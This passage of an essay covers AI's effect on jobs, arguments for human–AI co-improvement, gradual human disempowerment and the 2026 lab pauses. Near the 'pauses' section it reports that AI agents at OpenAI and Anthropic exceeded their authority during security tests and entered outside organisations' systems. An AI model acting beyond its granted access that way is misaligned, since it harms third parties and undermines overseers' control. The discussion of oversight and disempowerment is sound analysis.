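The size of this exception depends on what people want from one another. Someone who prefers a human doctor today may mainly want a reliable one, and could change their mind once machines are clearly safer. Few chess players earn a living from the game, despite its large audience. And if a small group owned most of the compute, everyone else's income would depend on how much human company and performance that group wanted to buy. Still, the desire for a person doesn't depend on that person being better than a machine at anything, so better machines may not remove it.

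### What payroll records show so far

Economists have looked for early signs of replacement in employment records. They usually rate each occupation's exposure to AI by how much of its work AI can do or how much its workers use AI, then compare employment over time in more and less exposed occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) did this with records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026.

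They found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no such gap. Because the gap is relative, employment in the exposed occupations need not have fallen by 19 per cent. If jobs for young people in less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, the same gap would mean that jobs in exposed ones had fallen from 100 to about 89, or by about 11 per cent. Total employment in the United States has risen by about 6 per cent since late 2022, including in the most exposed occupations, according to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026).

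In an earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) estimated the gap at 16 per cent and found it concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of augmenting it. Companies had adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people, and pay had changed much less. This differs from Restrepo's long run, in which people keep working at a wage set by compute.

Occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in other ways, so the gap could have other explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. The timing partly supports this. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year, whereas American interest rates had been rising since March. But rates began to fall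 in September 2024, and the gap has continued to widen.

Remote work is another possible cause. Much of the work that AI can do is done on a screen, so people can also do it from home. Companies may be reluctant to hire beginners whom they can't train in person, or may find it easier to send such jobs abroad. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that their results held when they excluded occupations that people can do remotely, and also when they excluded technology companies. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. AI probably accounts for part of it, though we can't tell how much from payroll records alone.

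A gap that affects only beginners now could matter for everyone later, because companies that stop training beginners will eventually have fewer experienced workers who know enough to check what the AI produces.

### Why jobs are a poor guide to a singularity

A singularity would begin with AI research, which employs a tiny fraction of the workforce. Laboratories could automate all of that research without visibly changing employment in a country with about 160 million jobs. A healthy labour market in 2026 is therefore no evidence against AI progress becoming self-sustaining in 2027.

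The gap for young workers doesn't show that a singularity is coming, either. It could keep widening for years even if AI stopped improving today, because many companies don't yet make full use of the systems they have.

More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, employment records showed no widespread job losses from AI, even though it had become far more capable. But the delay between ability and replacement may depend on the employer. Anthropic, which knows Claude well and has strong reasons to use it, went from almost never letting it lead research to letting it lead about a quarter of the work within six months. If other employers delegated work at a similar pace, AI could affect experienced workers before payroll records showed much sign of it.

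## Whether human direction makes augmentation the likely outcome

Some people expect machines to overtake us and still expect the result to be augmentation, because people are in charge of the work. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, for example, promises AI that increases people's capabilities and stays "subject to human control". The argument runs:

1. People design AI systems and decide what they are for.
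2. People prefer tools that serve them to machines that take their place.
3. People can stop or redirect the work if it goes badly.
4. So AI will extend human life rather than supplant it.

The word "people" refers to a different group in each premise and to everyone in the conclusion. A handful of companies design the most capable systems, employers and customers choose what to buy, and only governments or several companies together could stop the work everywhere. Each group could do what suits it and still help produce a result that most people would have rejected, as when drivers all choose the fastest road and cause a traffic jam.

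### Keeping people in the research loop

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), writing at Meta, propose designing AI for augmentation from the start. They want laboratories to give up the goal of AI that improves itself without people and instead build AI that is good at doing research with people, an approach they call co-improvement. People and AI would choose problems, invent methods, run experiments and analyse mistakes together, and both would get better at the work. Laboratories would train and test models for research collaboration, as they already do for programming.

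Weston and Foerster claim that having people and AI improve AI together would be faster and safer than having AI improve itself autonomously. They expect it to be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things, and AI cannot yet fully improve itself. They expect it to be safer because people could correct the direction at every step, whereas a system working alone might pursue a goal that leaves out what people need.

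Weston and Foerster's paper is a position paper and includes no experiments to test its claim about speed. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues supports the claim for now, since the agents' unaided research did not satisfy the original authors. But Weston and Foerster also expect AI to eventually surpass people by a large margin on every measure. People would then slow the research down, so the argument from speed would favour leaving them out.

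Anthropic has already met a mild form of this problem. It reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, with eight times as much code to read as in 2024. Claude now checks proposed changes for bugs before engineers can merge them. The company estimates that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website claude.ai. The check is useful, but if people hand more of the checking to AI at every bottleneck, they could drop out of the process without anyone having decided to remove them.

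Competition would make it hard to bring people back into AI development. Suppose a new generation of models takes ten months to develop with people involved and five without. After 20 months, a laboratory that keeps people involved is two generations behind a rival that doesn't. Safety would still be a good reason to involve people, but a laboratory that did so alone would fall behind, so bringing them back would probably take a law or an agreement between laboratories.

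Weston and Foerster want people to remain a necessary part of all decisions. Yet they expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Such a system wouldn't need people to do its research, so people would remain necessary only if a rule required it.

OpenAI has moved towards a similar position. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now describe a "tandem" of people and machines instead of full automation by 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. The company could also reverse this change.

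### Why employers may prefer a substitute

Most people would probably rather have a tool that makes them better at their job than a machine that does it for them. But employers choose most of the technology people use at work. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that researchers, companies and governments all have reasons to favour machines that imitate workers. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person.

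A tool that lets workers do something new makes them more valuable, so they can insist on a share of what it earns, but a machine that does what they already do takes away that bargaining power. A government could still tax the machine's owners and share out the money, but the recipients would be in a weak position if the owners or the government changed their minds. People who lose economic power tend to lose political power too, which leaves them no way to improve their situation.

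Ordinary incentives lead into the trap. Researchers who copy a human ability know it is possible because people have it, while useful tasks that nobody has done are harder to think of. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing task than to reorganise the company, and labour is the largest cost in almost every budget. Governments often tax wages more than capital. In the United States in 2021, the top federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. Employers also pay payroll taxes, so a company with a thousand workers generates far more tax than one that makes the same profit with none.

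Suppose a worker will do a job for $50,000 a year after tax, and taxes bring the employer's cost to $70,000. The employer would choose an untaxed machine that costs $60,000 a year, although the worker would have done the job for $10,000 less. If the government taxed both at the same rate, the worker would keep the job.

Brynjolfsson would remove or reverse this imbalance, for instance by expanding the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages in the United States. He also wants governments to support training, because a company that trains its workers may lose them to a competitor. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) suggests tax breaks and research funding for AI that complements workers, such as tools that help teachers adapt lessons to each pupil. Officials would have trouble identifying such tools, since a program that helps teachers in one school could let another school employ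 fewer of them. Brynjolfsson recognises this difficulty, which is one reason he sees an advantage in broad incentives over rules about particular technologies.

These policies matter most when people and machines cost about the same. If the machine's price fell to $5,000, the worker in the example would lose the job even if the government abolished all taxes on wages. Only a large subsidy, a ban or customers who insisted on a person could then save the job.

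Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more value than automation. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece, people would have had more leisure and plenty of clay pots, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since ancient times has come from new goods and services, and 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much further, but airlines employed more pilots because demand for flights grew so much.

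This is good evidence about machines that can do only part of a job. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues had examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. But while the story of Daedalus shows that new products are valuable, it doesn't show that people have to make them. An AI that could both invent and produce them would create that value without workers.

### How people could lose influence gradually

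People can redirect AI only if they keep their influence over companies and governments. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose this influence even if AI improved slowly and no AI system ever tried to seize power. They say economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present partly because of deliberate choices, such as voting. The other reason they give is that these systems can't run without people, a dependence that AI could remove.

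Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of output pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. If AI did the work, the money would go elsewhere, and companies would produce for whoever had it. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose to faster competitors. People would have less reason to train for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make the economy depend on AI sooner.

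In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. People might get little warning from wages, which, in a simplified projection in the paper, rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones.

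On this account, culture is a competition between ideas, habits and stories that spread from person to person. Some harm the people who adopt them, but communities that adopted very destructive ones tended to fail, and the ideas usually disappeared with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people saw, a destructive idea could keep spreading without a healthy human community to sustain it. AI could also learn how to hold people's attention faster than people learned to resist.

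Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted these conversations and journalists wrote about them, so the character entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies then behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the character spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

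States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This has given rulers a reason to educate their citizens and extend their rights, and it means police and soldiers can refuse orders. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could too, and with automated police and surveillance it would have less to fear from protests. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to recommend and draft laws and interpret existing ones.

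Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can simply move the problem. If the state taxed AI and paid everybody an income, people would depend on the state instead of employers, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Companies could also use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion. Moravec's plan for a comfortable human retirement has the same weakness.

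One proposed remedy is to track what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue, and people could have AI delegates argue for their interests. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because people will be more tempted to get around a limit the more money it costs them. They wrote in January 2025 that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

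### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička says he thinks this scenario underestimates people. He points out that all its feedback loops make matters worse, whereas people in real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over it. He borrows an image from Roland's book *War and Technology*, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through. He also expects that the approach of a technological singularity could cause upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technological one arrived.

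This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which people gradually lose power without resisting. Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *AI #195* that by November 2026, opponents of AI were organising a protest at Anthropic and suing AI companies to make them stop.

But resistance works best while people still have something to withhold. A strike puts no pressure on an employer who doesn't need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, and argue that AI would weaken all of them. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance early, when it is most likely to succeed, but not to think it would still work later. Conflict could also backfire if it led frightened governments to automate their police sooner.

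### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

Good's hopes for the first ultraintelligent machine depended on its being "docile enough", but AI systems in 2026 have not always been docile. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had exceeded their authority during security tests and entered the systems of outside organisations. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that researchers were only beginning to understand how to analyse the simplest decision-making systems, "let alone machines intelligent enough to design their own successors".

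OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and announced a wider pause in September, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. He added that AI companies had no formal agreement to follow such rules.

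The pauses show that a company can still stop its own systems when it wants to. They are weaker evidence that the industry can slow down, because each company chose what to pause and when to resume. By the second half of November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models, and by METR's estimate Anthropic's progress had sped up. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

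The heads of these companies have asked for a slower pace. The phrase "pacing the frontier", also the title of a letter on the subject, was already familiar in August. In September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies and cooperation between countries. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *AI #197* that Amodei later wrote a second part with five elements he wants in AI legislation, and that OpenAI will admit at least some form of embedded evaluators.

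Such evaluators are useful only if companies give them enough information. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not let METR compare the computing power it used to make models more capable with the power it used to make them safer. METR also could not publish the company's own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms. An evaluator under these restrictions would find it hard to confirm to the public that a company had slowed down.

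In November Pachocki proposed a common speed limit based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. Laboratories would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect model has a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible score. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) lists scores of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models, so these figures must use some other scale, probably a logarithmic one.

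Pachocki did not name a first limit, and no binding agreement exists. He concedes that reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. A laboratory could therefore stay within the limit while its AI researchers kept getting better, the progress that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

### What a joint slowdown would require

Anthropic says that a pause by one laboratory would change who was in front but achieve much less than a joint pause. It expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a laboratory that cheated could take the lead. Countries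 have verified arms-control treaties, but building the necessary systems and trust took decades.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that if the United States slowed down, China would be less likely to overtake it than many people think, because Chinese laboratories learn so much from American ones. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American ones. If American companies held new models back for another six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait longer to learn from them too, but research inside American laboratories wouldn't slow down. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would slow it, and ChinaTalk expects that the United States would then lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. The estimates are rough, but they weaken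 the common objection that no country can risk slowing down first.

The American government has shown little wish to test this. In September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the country would not slow down. The White House did plan to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, as Siegler notes, but a laboratory can use a model for its own research without releasing it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Amodei says that in four years, the length of one presidential term, AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

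Even a successful pause would leave open what people should do with a superintelligence that obeyed them. People who let it make their decisions would probably do better than those who made their own, so competition could lead to an unplanned handover of power. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) says that Ball's team at OpenAI is studying how to restructure a free society so that individuals keep their rights and agency. Mowshowitz also opposes a handover, but he replies that opposing it is not a plan, and that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build a superintelligence without a plan. Critics accuse Anthropic of planning a handover, and Amodei has answered them at length. In *AI #196* (thezvi), Mowshowitz says the company has no plan at all.
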